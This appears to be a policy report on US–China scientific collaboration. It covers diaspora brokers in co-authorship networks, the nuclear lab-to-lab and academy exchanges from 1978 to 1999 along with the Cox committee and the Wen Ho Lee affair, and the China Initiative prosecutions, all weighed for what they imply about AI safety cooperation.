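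Suppose three American researchers have all worked with one another, and so have three Chinese researchers, but no American has worked with any of the Chinese researchers. A seventh researcher, the broker, has worked with all six. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six, six pairs are within the same trio and can talk directly. The other nine each consist of an American and a Chinese researcher who are connected only through the broker, so the broker's score is 9. If the broker leaves, all nine pairs lose contact.

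If a second broker joins who has also worked with all six, each of the nine pairs has two equally short chains, one through each broker. Each broker then gets half a point per pair, so the first broker's score falls from 9 to 4.5. No pair loses contact if one of the brokers leaves. A high score can therefore mean that too much depends on one person, and a program that lowered the score by creating more brokers would make the network stronger.

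Wang, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Chinese-American Scientists in China-US Scientific Collaboration*, examined nanotechnology papers written jointly by researchers in the two countries from 2007 to 2010. They looked up authors one by one and counted as Chinese-American only those who were born in mainland China, took a first degree there, then trained in the United States and worked there full-time. Of the 83 US-based authors with ten or more papers in the data, 69 fit this description. Thirty of the 69 also held guest, adjunct or chair professorships in China.

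The main network contained 204 authors. The 93 who worked in the United States had an average betweenness score of 1,168, about a third higher than the average of 871 for the 111 who worked in China. Wang and colleagues conclude that Chinese-American scientists tend to be more central, but this comparison is between countries of work and does not show how Chinese-Americans compare with other scientists in the United States. Their biographical details allow a limited comparison. Of the 22 US-based authors with scores above 1,000, 20 (91 percent) had first degrees from mainland China, while the Chinese-American share of prolific US-based authors was 83 percent. Chinese-American scientists therefore held most of the central positions mainly because they did most of the joint research. Any further tendency to act as brokers was small and, with only 22 people, could be due to chance.

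The two highest-scoring American authors both worked at US national laboratories. One, at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, also became a chair professor at Fudan University in Shanghai in 2007. The other, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, accepted a place in the Thousand Talents Program in 2008 and took a full-time post in China in January 2011. Such a move need not end a tie, since the scientist can keep working with former colleagues, but it changes where the broker lives and which country's rules apply.

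Co-authorship records also leave out a lot of contact. Two scientists who met through a broker and now exchange messages every week will look unconnected until they publish together. Losing a broker may therefore do less damage than the arithmetic implies, especially if the broker has already introduced many scientists to each other.

### Are joint papers better?

AlShebli and colleagues also compared how many citations joint US–China AI papers and papers that each country produced without the other received in their first two years. They matched papers by year, team size and the institution of the last author, who usually heads the laboratory. Throughout the two decades, papers led from China gained more citations when they had a US-based co-author. For papers led from the United States, a co-author in China made no difference in the first decade, but in the last five years the joint papers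 gained significantly more citations.

The advantage remained when they compared papers by the same last author, counted citations over five years, or excluded citations from the author's own country. It was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science. But joint papers were still a small fraction of either country's output, and the data end in 2021, before the rise of large language models and the latest changes in how often the two countries publish together.

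China gained more citations from working with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada than from working with the United States, while America's most cited partnership was with China. AlShebli and colleagues cautiously suggest that the United States may have more to lose than China if the two countries stop working together.

A returnee's knowledge can also reach colleagues who never went abroad. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from a Stanford research center on China's economy, summarizes a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou. They studied more than 600,000 papers in leading chemistry, physics and life science journals. They found that the number of scientists returning to China each year grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. When a scientist in China first wrote a paper with a returnee, a citation-based measure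 of the scientist's work rose by about 8 percent in the same year and about 15 percent after three years.

The study looked at scientists who already had co-authors outside China, to separate what returnees bring from the general benefits of foreign collaboration. The gain could come from expertise, contacts or knowing how to get a paper into a top journal. It was concentrated in chemistry and physics, and weak or absent in the life sciences. The study did not cover AI.

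### From research to safety cooperation

People choose whether to move, and those who do may be unusually sociable, ambitious or interested in the other country, so they might have built foreign ties even if they had stayed. AlShebli and colleagues matched researchers on career length, output and citations, but could not match them on these traits. Who moves also changes over time and varies by field. According to SCCEI, the strongest US-based Chinese chemists became more likely to return relative to weaker ones, while the shift was smaller in physics and the life sciences.

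Selection would be a serious problem for someone planning to create ties by paying for exchanges, because people who went only for the money might not stay in touch. It matters less to someone choosing whom to invite to a meeting next month, because a researcher in Boston who has written papers with a colleague in Shanghai for ten years already has that tie, whatever caused it.

Collaborating on papers and patents is also very different from cooperating on policy. Two researchers can usually write a paper without involving a government, and both get credit for it. To produce a shared assessment of AI risk, they might have to sign conclusions that embarrass an employer or a ministry. An incident channel works only if officials on both sides agree to answer.

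There is some evidence that diaspora ties reach officials. In the Silicon Valley survey, 35 percent of respondents from Mainland China met mainland officials at least sometimes. But interviews suggested that the officials usually wanted investment, the return of engineers and companies, or advice on financial and regulatory conditions. The survey did not cover access to American officials, which safety cooperation would also need. The engineers' associations also lacked the common policy aim that Haas requires of an epistemic community. Saxenian's Brookings article *Brain Circulation* describes them as groups for professional and technical advancement rather than traditional political or lobbying organizations.

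The same ties can carry commercial or military knowledge. Matloff warned in 2002 that some people would read "sharing technology" as a euphemism for industrial espionage, and cited the arrest of three current or former visa holders from China on suspicion of passing secrets from the American company Lucent to a Chinese firm. The arrests do not prove guilt. The survey did not ask whether the information that engineers shared was secret, and most of it may have been public or harmless. Still, Kerr's estimates imply that these networks help foreign industries grow. A development economist would welcome that growth, but an American official who regards China as a rival might object to it.

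How much this matters for AI safety depends on what people share. A description of how an accident happened, or an agreed definition of a failed test, may not help a competitor much. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could prevent accidents, but it could also improve a commercial product or a weapon. Joint testing can unintentionally expose details of how a system works. A researcher who has worked in both countries may be good at judging which information is safe to share, but companies and governments are unlikely to leave that decision to one person.

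## What did such ties do for US–China nuclear arms control?

Qian Xuesen was a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who had examined German V-2 rockets for the US Army. In 1950 American authorities revoked his security clearance, claiming that he had befriended communists in the 1930s. When he tried to travel to China, officials arrested him over documents he was taking with him. They never prosecuted him, but they held him in jail and then under house arrest. In 1955 they deported him to China, where he became the scientific leader of its missile program.

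Historians dispute how much Qian contributed to China's missiles. In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox linked him to the Titan, an early American intercontinental missile, which would mean that he had taken home knowledge of long-range weapons. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) replied in *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University, that he had probably never worked on the Titan and that there was no evidence he had spied for China. They accepted that his training and intelligence helped the Chinese program. But the American rockets he knew were short-range designs of the 1940s. The Soviet Union was also helping China build missiles for part of his time in charge, so it is hard to say how the program would have fared without him.

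Qian took his skills to China and never went back to the United States. Other American-trained scientists who returned to China at about the same time renewed their American contacts, and some later discussed arms control with Americans.

### Two former students and a physicist

The historian Zuoyue Wang writes in *Controlled Exchanges* (2019) that a friendship between two physicists, Zhu Guangya and T. D. Lee, helped to open US–China talks on nuclear arms control in 1988. Both were in a small group of students whom China's Nationalist government sent to the United States in 1946 to learn how to make atomic bombs, which American security rules made impossible. Zhu took a doctorate in nuclear physics at the University of Michigan, returned to China in 1950 and later organized the work on its first atomic bomb. Lee stayed in America and shared the 1957 Nobel Prize in Physics.

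On the American side, the talks were sought by Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who later criticized the Cox committee. He chaired the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which was already meeting Soviet scientists in private. Panofsky was well regarded in Beijing because he advised the Chinese government on building a particle collider, a role Lee had recommended him for.

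On May 23, 1988, Panofsky met about 30 Chinese scientists and defense analysts. They included Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, and Chen Nengkuan, who had returned from the United States in 1955 and worked on detonating the first Chinese bombs. Zhu, whose support Panofsky needed for any further talks, stayed away. Lee arranged for the two men to have lunch the next day and wrote to Nie Rongzhen, a marshal who still had influence over nuclear policy, to vouch for Panofsky. Over lunch Zhu warned of "political sensitivity" but promised to do his best.

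The first formal meeting took place in Beijing that October. Zhu had obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Hu Side, a weapons scientist who took part, recalled that the Chinese delegates reported every night to Zhu, who suggested what they should ask and say. The State Department had briefed the Americans before they left. The meetings lapsed after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989 but resumed in California in 1991, when Zhu visited the United States for the first time since 1950. By then China had set up a permanent group under Zhu as a counterpart to Panofsky's committee. All its members were government employees, so the talks were closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2.

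Lee introduced people and vouched for them. Zhu's assistant, Zou Yunhua, later wrote that this made the exchanges possible, though Wang could not establish whether the letter to Nie had any effect. Zhu obtained permission and directed the Chinese side. Panofsky proposed the talks and chose many of their topics.

It is harder to tell whether the talks changed Chinese policy. China had insisted on a right to "peaceful" (civilian) nuclear explosions, but gave this up when it joined the main nuclear treaties in the 1990s. Panofsky thought the talks had probably helped. The Chinese physicist He Zuoxiu, who had argued with him about such explosions, did change his mind, but insisted that the reason was radioactive pollution, not anything Panofsky had told him.

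Richard Garwin, another member of the American committee, credited the talks with helping lead China to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. But Zhu and his colleagues had expected such a treaty and had persuaded their government to speed up its nuclear tests before one came. China announced a moratorium on testing in July 1996, hours after the last test in the series. Most of the relevant Chinese archives are closed, so outsiders cannot determine how much the talks mattered.

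Other results are easier to document. Zhu began training Chinese specialists in the physics of arms control, and in 2008 the two groups published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms. The evidence of access on both sides is also much better than for the US–Soviet contacts before the 1972 missile defense treaty, because Zhu was both a participant and a senior official. However, his official role makes the Chinese group's independence doubtful.

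### Visits between the weapons laboratories

A separate set of contacts linked the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories and depended less on Chinese scientists trained in the United States. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico from 1986 to 1997, describes these contacts firsthand in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*.

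Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, was the main organizer on the Chinese side. In 1964 he had been a postdoctoral researcher in Copenhagen alongside Ray Nix, an American who later worked at Los Alamos, and the two had stayed in touch. Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in July 1978 and gave a talk about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Few people, even in China, knew how close he was to the weapons program.

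C. N. Yang, the Chinese-American physicist who had shared the Nobel Prize with Lee, had a smaller part. In January 1979 he and Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, attended a buffet dinner in Washington with Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb. Agnew did not know about Wang's role when he told him that he was interested in "defense science". Agnew was later invited to China through Yang Fujia. In 1982, after leaving Los Alamos for private industry, he became the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nur nuclear test site, and he took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyze.

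During that visit, Chinese specialists asked for American help with electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The US Department of Energy refused on the grounds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew considered the refusal shortsighted.

Five more Americans, three of whom worked on intelligence about foreign weapons, visited Lop Nur in 1990. Yanliang Pan reports in the *Foreign Service Journal* that what the visitors learned about the site's geology and the depth of its tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. Since 1984, American laboratories had also been training Chinese civilian specialists to keep track of nuclear material. By July 1994, five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories, and they went on to build China's own system for tracking the material.

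### The Arms Control Technical Exchange Program

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Hecker worried that China's nuclear material might be as poorly guarded as Russia's. He went to China twice in 1994, after six senior members of its nuclear complex had toured the American laboratories. Yang Fujia advised him that he could come as a scientist and deal directly with the weapons scientists, or come as an official and go through the military authorities, but with "no mixing". On the second trip his hosts talked freely about weapons safety and the coming test ban, but did not tell him that their organization was conducting a nuclear test that week.

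Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, which he thought would build trust, and then move on to sensitive subjects such as the safety of nuclear weapons. The State Department approved a narrower program. In January 1995 the directors of the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, proposed it to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the academy accepted. Officials from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the White House and the US arms control agency had to approve every topic. They allowed work on monitoring technology, verification of the test ban, atmospheric modeling, and protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and later added export controls.

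The largest project was a demonstration of how to account for nuclear material. The operator of a vault measures how much plutonium or enriched uranium it contains, compares the result with the written records, and uses locks and sensors to make sure nothing leaves between measurements. According to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), written by Sandia's manager for the China projects, the Chinese supplied the room, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied sensors, alarm displays and software. The demonstration opened near Beijing in July 1998.

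Not every proposal succeeded. In 1996 the Americans suggested jointly analyzing the ground vibrations from mine blasts, so that monitors would not mistake them for nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because the data might help outsiders work out the power of its past explosions. A 1997 workshop on export controls was more popular, and 18 Chinese weapons scientists traveled 28 hours to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, too soon for the workshop to have caused them.

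In a chapter of the Stanford critique, Marco Di Capua, a physicist responsible for Chinese affairs in Livermore's arms control group, describes the program's security controls. Chinese visitors could not enter classified areas, except for the director's office when protocol required it. Counterintelligence staff checked the visitors' backgrounds, warned American travelers about attempts to draw information from them, and questioned them when they returned. Americans traveled to China as a group with their own interpreters, and they spoke English even if they knew Chinese. This made private conversations less likely, but it also removed an advantage of including Chinese-speaking scientists. At its peak, the program paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. Each country covered its own costs.

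China gained better ways to guard its nuclear material and some of the technical knowledge it needed to take part in the test ban. The United States gained contacts in a weapons complex it knew little about. The American embassy called the export workshop the "only inroad" into the complex's military side.

The table separates the work of Chinese scientists who had trained or settled in the United States from that of everyone else.

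| Exchange | Scientists who had trained or settled in the US | Other scientists | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy talks, from 1988 | Lee made introductions; Zhu obtained permission and directed the Chinese side | Panofsky proposed the talks; weapons scientists from both countries joined them | Central Military Commission gave clearance; State Department briefed the Americans |
| Laboratory visits, 1978–1990 | C. N. Yang joined the dinner where Agnew met Wang Ganchang | Nix and Yang Fujia kept in touch after Copenhagen; Yang Fujia arranged the visits to Lop Nur | Energy Department refused to help with weapon locks |
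| Exchange program, 1995–1999 | No prominent role in published accounts | Hecker, Yang Fujia and Hu Side prepared the way; laboratory staff ran the projects | American agencies chose the permitted topics; Chinese military authorities oversaw their side |

Diaspora ties mattered most before the two sides knew each other, and less once governments had authorized a program and the laboratories could write to one another directly.

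### The Cox committee's case

The Cox committee began work in June 1998, after reports that American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China, and in October it extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Its Republican and Democratic members approved its report unanimously, and a declassified version appeared in May 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a background report for Congress last updated in 2006, the committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W88, the most advanced, and would use it in its next generation of weapons. The evidence included a secret Chinese document that an informant gave the CIA in 1995.

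The committee also criticized the laboratory exchanges. It argued that China's weapons scientists came to gather intelligence and misled their hosts about their aims, and that the visits let them approach Americans outside official meetings. It added that the US government had never properly weighed the risks of the exchanges against the benefits.

Good evidence supported parts of this case. In April 1999, American intelligence agencies confirmed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and judged that this information had "probably accelerated" the Chinese program. Scientific visits had also led to at least one disclosure. Peter H. Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted in 1997 that during a 1985 trip to China he had given nuclear scientists there classified information about using lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. The Energy Department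 had since declassified that information.

Another incident bears directly on the committee's worry about unofficial meetings. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born physicist at Los Alamos, made an approved visit to a Chinese weapons institute in June 1988. He said that during the visit two Chinese scientists came to his hotel room and asked about the detonation points in a nuclear warhead. One was Hu Side, who had attended Panofsky's meeting the month before. Wen Ho Lee said he refused to discuss the subject, but he did not report the question until 1998.

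### The critics' replies

In the Stanford critique, Panofsky argued that readers of the declassified report could not judge how much China had learned from spying and how much from published work or its own research. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that almost all its important findings rested on classified evidence. The critics had therefore not seen the strongest part of the case, and the public still can't check it.

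The intelligence agencies did have access to classified evidence, and their conclusions were more cautious than the committee's. They could not determine how much each source of information had contributed, or whether China had obtained blueprints. They also saw no sign that China had yet used the information to modernize its deployed missiles. A presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman endorsed this assessment, though it was scathing about security at the Energy Department. The board rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that it had nearly copied the W88.

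Di Capua maintained that discussions in the exchange program had never come close to anything that could help China's weapons designers. He had helped to run the program, so he had a stake in defending it, and controls on visitors cannot prove that nobody said too much. But the program could not have been the source of any leak behind the Chinese document that raised the alarm about the W88, because that document was written in 1988, seven years before the program began. Such a leak could in principle have come through the laboratory visits of the 1980s, though no public evidence shows that it did.

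Hecker's account also complicates the defense, because he believes that Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories recruited people, tested computer models and tied experiments to them. Scientists who returned to China after training in the West brought back the same kind of knowledge, which helped turn the Chinese weapons academy into a modern research organization. All of this was legal, and rules about classified information would not have stopped it. An American who wanted the Chinese weapons program to remain backward could reasonably have objected to these contacts even if no secrets had leaked.

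### Wen Ho Lee and the end of the program

The FBI had been investigating the W88 leak since 1995 and had settled on Wen Ho Lee as its suspect. Its New Mexico office had doubts, and in November 1998 recommended looking at ten other people. On March 6, 1999, the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the laboratory dismissed Lee. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling weapons information, but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail without bail, much of it in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000, and the judge apologized to him.

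Wen Ho Lee had broken security rules by copying restricted weapons files onto an unclassified computer system and onto tapes, which he said he did to make backups. Hecker calls the violations egregious and thinks the charge to which Lee pleaded guilty understated them. But Hecker also writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Members of Congress asked whether investigators had singled Lee out because of his ancestry. The question of whether investigators were targeting people for their ancestry came up again in 2018 with the Justice Department's China Initiative.

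The exchange program had started to collapse before his dismissal. The committee's main conclusions became public early in 1999, and in February Chinese institutes postponed joint work on the test ban and a visit by American officials. China's top arms control diplomat, Sha Zukang, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because his presence at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further. In October Congress suspended visits to the laboratories by citizens of China and other countries considered sensitive, though the energy secretary could make exceptions. The Chinese government formally broke off the exchanges, but by then American agencies and Congress were also discouraging contact.

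### What was lost, and what recovered

In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side in Beijing to discuss resuming cooperation. Hu was in favor, but the general in charge of China's weapons research wanted a letter from the US government stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Chinese would not drop the condition, partly because the espionage accusations had humiliated them at home, where even friends and relatives believed they had copied American designs. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration sent the letter.

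Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material across eight Chinese sites. A joint project also led to a nuclear security training center, which opened in Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes the weapons complex learned from these civilian projects, but says he can't be sure how much because direct contact with it had ended. American scientists also lost the chance to discuss weapons safety and test ban verification with the people who designed Chinese warheads. The break with America did not isolate China's weapons scientists, who worked with their Russian counterparts from the early 1990s until at least 2020.

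The unofficial channels survived better. Chinese weapons scientists kept meeting the National Academy's committee after 1999, and Hecker organized workshops with them for more than a decade after moving to Stanford in 2005. Some of this work resembled a shared risk assessment. The Chinese participants at first considered nuclear terrorism a foreign problem, and it took several visits and workshops to persuade them to study the danger in China. Hecker also compared notes with Hu Side after each of his seven trips to North Korea, and both sides passed what they had learned to their governments. Hecker briefed every US administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's, but he admits that his assessments of North Korea had little effect on US policy.

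Even these contacts have since shrunk. China restricted foreign travel by its participants after 2013, the United States sharply limited civilian nuclear exports to China in 2018, and the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the workshops. In 2026 Hecker described nuclear technical cooperation as essentially nonexistent and Track 2 talks as limited. He thinks the lost exchanges could have prepared the way for official arms control talks. He may be right, but he helped create the program, and the two countries had many other reasons not to negotiate.

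### How far AI is comparable

Some of this experience applies to AI. A researcher trusted in both countries could introduce an American who tests AI systems to the right Chinese official, as Lee did for Panofsky, but the official would still need permission from superiors. Developers may also refuse to share test results for the same reason that the Chinese institute withheld its seismic data, because the results would reveal how capable their systems are. And a theft scandal could end a joint AI safety program even if the program was not involved.

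The organizations involved in AI are very different, however. Both countries' nuclear weapons laboratories worked for their governments, which could tell them to cooperate, fund the work and decide what was secret. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and they have commercial secrets to protect from each other as well as from foreign states. A letter from the State Department would not oblige an American company to open its laboratory to a Chinese competitor. The companies also employ many researchers who studied in China, whereas Chinese scientists came to the American weapons laboratories as visitors and stayed outside the classified areas. People with ties to China are therefore much closer to the sensitive work in AI, which would make them better-informed intermediaries but also exposes them to more suspicion.

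Nuclear material is also much easier to keep track of than software. If someone steals plutonium from a vault, the next measurement should show that some is missing. If someone copies a trained AI model's file, the original is still there, and an inventory would find nothing missing. Monitors in another country can detect most nuclear explosions by the vibrations in the ground, but a dangerous experiment on an AI model need not produce any signal outside the building. The specialized chips that run AI can be counted, but a count does not show what the chips are doing.

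Nuclear cooperation could also proceed slowly. Almost 20 years passed between Agnew's dinner in Washington and the demonstration near Beijing, but the methods demonstrated were still useful because plutonium had not changed. AI companies release new models every few months, so a testing procedure that took even two years to negotiate might not suit the systems in use when both sides signed it.

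## Why did the United States investigate these researchers, and what followed?

Contacts that could help the two countries discuss AI accidents can also be used to pass on trade secrets. On November 1, 2018, the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter espionage and technology theft on behalf of the Chinese government, as Kwok recounts in *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement* (2022). It soon extended to university scientists accused of leaving Chinese posts or grants off official forms. Critics asked, as they had in the case of Wen Ho Lee, whether investigators were choosing suspects by ancestry. The department dropped the name in February 2022, but it still investigates researchers with links to China.

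### The security case

Matthew Olsen, who ended the initiative as head of the department's national security division, still considered the threat serious. Olsen (2022) said in *Countering Nation-State Threats* that prosecutors had recently brought four espionage cases involving China, and that Chinese agents had stolen everything from semiconductor technology to seeds developed for making medicines. The House Appropriations Committee later stated that 80 percent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of trade secret cases had at least some connection to China. Chu and Hirono, two members of Congress, quoted these figures in a letter opposing the committee's conclusions. Both figures are shares of the cases that prosecutors brought, so extra attention to China would raise them, but some researchers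 have admitted to theft.

Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple, worked for about ten years in separate laboratories at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio. They pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal the hospital's trade secrets about exosomes, which are tiny sacs released by cells and can help doctors detect and treat disease. While still working there, they had set up a company in China to sell kits based on the research and had received benefits from Chinese government agencies. Judges sent both to prison in 2021. They have since lost their US citizenship, as Razdan reported in *‘Lack of moral character’* (2026).

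Chinese talent-recruitment programs such as Thousand Talents could pay scientists to work in China while they kept their American jobs. Joining one was not a crime, but an American agency that funds the same scientist needs to know about the post to judge whether the scientist has time for the project, whether another government is paying for the same work, and who will own the results. Research security rules, which are meant to stop theft, undisclosed foreign funding and the diversion of research to military use, therefore require scientists to declare such posts.

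Even honest scientists may face pressure from Beijing. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and many researchers abroad have parents or siblings in China. Olsen described Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to force certain Chinese nationals to return home. Its agents threatened one man's daughter over social media and brought his elderly father from China to warn him that his family would suffer if he stayed in America. The department charged nine people, and a jury convicted three of them in 2023. The case shows that Beijing can pressure people in the United States through their families, but the man was not a scientist, and the case does not show that Beijing uses such methods to obtain research.

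Recruitment apparently continues. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that prosecutors said posed as consulting companies and offered paid research to people with national security expertise (DiMolfetta, *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds*, 2026). An AI safety expert who has advised the government might receive a similar offer and mistake it for an ordinary invitation.

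### The prosecutions

The Justice Department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case. MIT Technology Review compiled its own list in December 2021 and found 77 cases. About a quarter involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers the theft of trade secrets, and almost a third concerned research integrity, mainly the failure to disclose Chinese affiliations. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of defendants had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that investigators openly pursued about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen.

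The table lists five of the best-known cases. They are not a representative sample.

| Defendant | Main allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yu Zhou and Li Chen, Nationwide Children's Hospital | Stealing trade secrets | Both pleaded guilty and went to prison |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lying about a Chinese post and income | A jury convicted him in 2021 |
| Feng Tao, University of Kansas | Hiding a Chinese post | A jury convicted him on four counts in 2022; judges had overturned all four by July 2024 |
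| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Hiding a Chinese affiliation from NASA | The jury could not agree; the judge acquitted him in 2021 |
| Gang Chen, MIT | Hiding Chinese affiliations from the Energy Department | Prosecutors dropped all charges in 2022 |

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, on January 14, 2021. Prosecutors accused him of leaving several Chinese affiliations out of a grant application to the Department of Energy and of failing to report a Chinese bank account. They also pointed to millions of dollars from a Chinese university, but MIT said the money was for an agreement with MIT itself. To prove fraud, prosecutors had to show that the omissions could have affected the department's decision. Energy Department officials told them that the application had not required Chen to list the affiliations and that he would have received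 the grant even if he had. The prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022. By then MIT had closed his laboratory and his research group had dispersed.

Charles Lieber, a chemist who is not of Chinese descent, did conceal a Chinese post. His Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology promised up to $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and money for a laboratory. When American investigators asked about the program in 2018, he denied taking part. A jury convicted him of making false statements, filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account, and the judge sentenced him to six months of home confinement. Prosecutors never accused him of passing secrets to China. He has since become the founding director of a research institute in Shenzhen, according to *China lures away at least 105 American scientific minds* (2026), a New York Post article that a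 technology site republished.

A failed prosecution can still take up years of a scientist's life. Feng Tao was the first academic of Chinese descent prosecutors charged under the initiative, and his was the last such case to end. Hu Xijin (2026), a Chinese newspaper commentator, writes in *华裔科学家正加速“叛离”美国，中国接得住吗？* that a visiting student who had demanded credit as an author on Tao's papers reported him anonymously. Tao lost his job and wore an electronic ankle monitor for long periods before an appeals court threw out the last count.

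### Why the department ended it

Olsen began a review soon after taking office in late 2021. He concluded that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's work, but that grouping the cases under one label had created a harmful impression that prosecutors applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China, or viewed people with racial or family ties to the country differently. Scientists had also told the department that its grant fraud cases were discouraging legitimate research.

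Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech enabled threats* (2022) notes that the department had lost several prominent cases against scientists before the announcement. Olsen still told reporters that he stood behind the pending cases, according to WFDD (2022), an American public radio station. In future academic cases, his division would weigh the evidence of intent, whether the undisclosed information was material, and any connection to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would be less likely to face charges.

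Critics on both sides were unsatisfied. Grassley (2022), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected in a letter that China was the leading source of espionage investigations. Xie and colleagues wrote that the department had dropped the initiative's official name but kept its substance.

### Has it returned?

Congress has not restored the initiative. A bill to revive it passed the House in September 2024 but did not become law. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report directed the department to restore the initiative's policies, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. Lawmakers removed the instruction in January 2026, after more than 1,000 professors, scientists and others had opposed it, according to Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government's controversial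 'China Initiative' fails*.

Some defense lawyers say investigations increased anyway. Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who had defended Gang Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that he was seeing a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reported that most had not led to charges, but that some clients had had their homes searched or been stopped at the border. Defense lawyers see only the people who seek their help, so this is evidence of continued pressure but does not show its extent. In *重启“中国行动计划”？* (Zhang Mengran, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, Fisher describes a shift from prosecutions to civil lawsuits, visa cancellations and questioning at the border, which he calls quieter but more effective.

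Some recent criminal cases concern biological materials rather than grant forms. Federal agents arrested a Chinese researcher from Indiana University at a Chicago airport on suspicion of smuggling DNA from *E. coli* bacteria. Zhang calls the material a harmless research sample, whereas the FBI director portrayed the case as part of a threat to the economy and food supply. The government has also prosecuted five Chinese researchers at the University of Michigan, according to the World Socialist Web Site, which opposes the prosecutions (*Campus police report sheds new light on suicide of University of Michigan*, 2026). Danhao Wang, a semiconductor researcher there, died by suicide in March 2026, shortly after federal agents questioned him, though the timing alone does not establish a cause.

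### How many scientists left?

Xie and colleagues used a database of scientific papers to count researchers of Chinese descent who first published from an American address and later only from addresses abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published study by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, gives 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. According to the summary, annual departures increased by 75 percent after the initiative began, and the initiative was a significant "push factor".

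Moves to China clearly rose over the long term, but it is unclear how much the initiative contributed. Adding up the fields in the 2022 preprint's table of moves to China gives 370 moves in 2010, 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. The number grew by 49 percent from 2015 to 2018, before the initiative could have had much effect, and by 40 percent from 2018 to 2021. Chinese universities were also offering more money and better laboratories throughout this period, and from 2020 the pandemic disrupted travel and research.

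Xie and colleagues identified people of Chinese descent by matching authors' surnames against a list of 832 common Chinese surnames. Like other surname counts, theirs measures ancestry, not professional ties. It can include people with no Chinese ancestry whose surname is spelled like a Chinese one, such as Long, and it misses people who changed their surnames after marriage. An author's first paper had to have an American address, so the count also leaves out anyone who published in China before moving to America. The method may still be adequate for following a trend, since most of these errors probably change slowly.

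The counts also aren't adjusted for the number of Chinese-descent scientists in America. If that number doubled and each person was as likely to leave as before, departures would double. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the number who returned to China was very small compared with the number who remained.

### What scientists said they feared

From December 2021 to March 2022, the Asian American Scholar Forum surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Xie and colleagues analyzed 1,304 responses. Sixty-one percent of respondents had thought about leaving the United States, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants were considering not applying for more. Among 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66 percent worried that collaborating with Chinese researchers would put them under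 suspicion.

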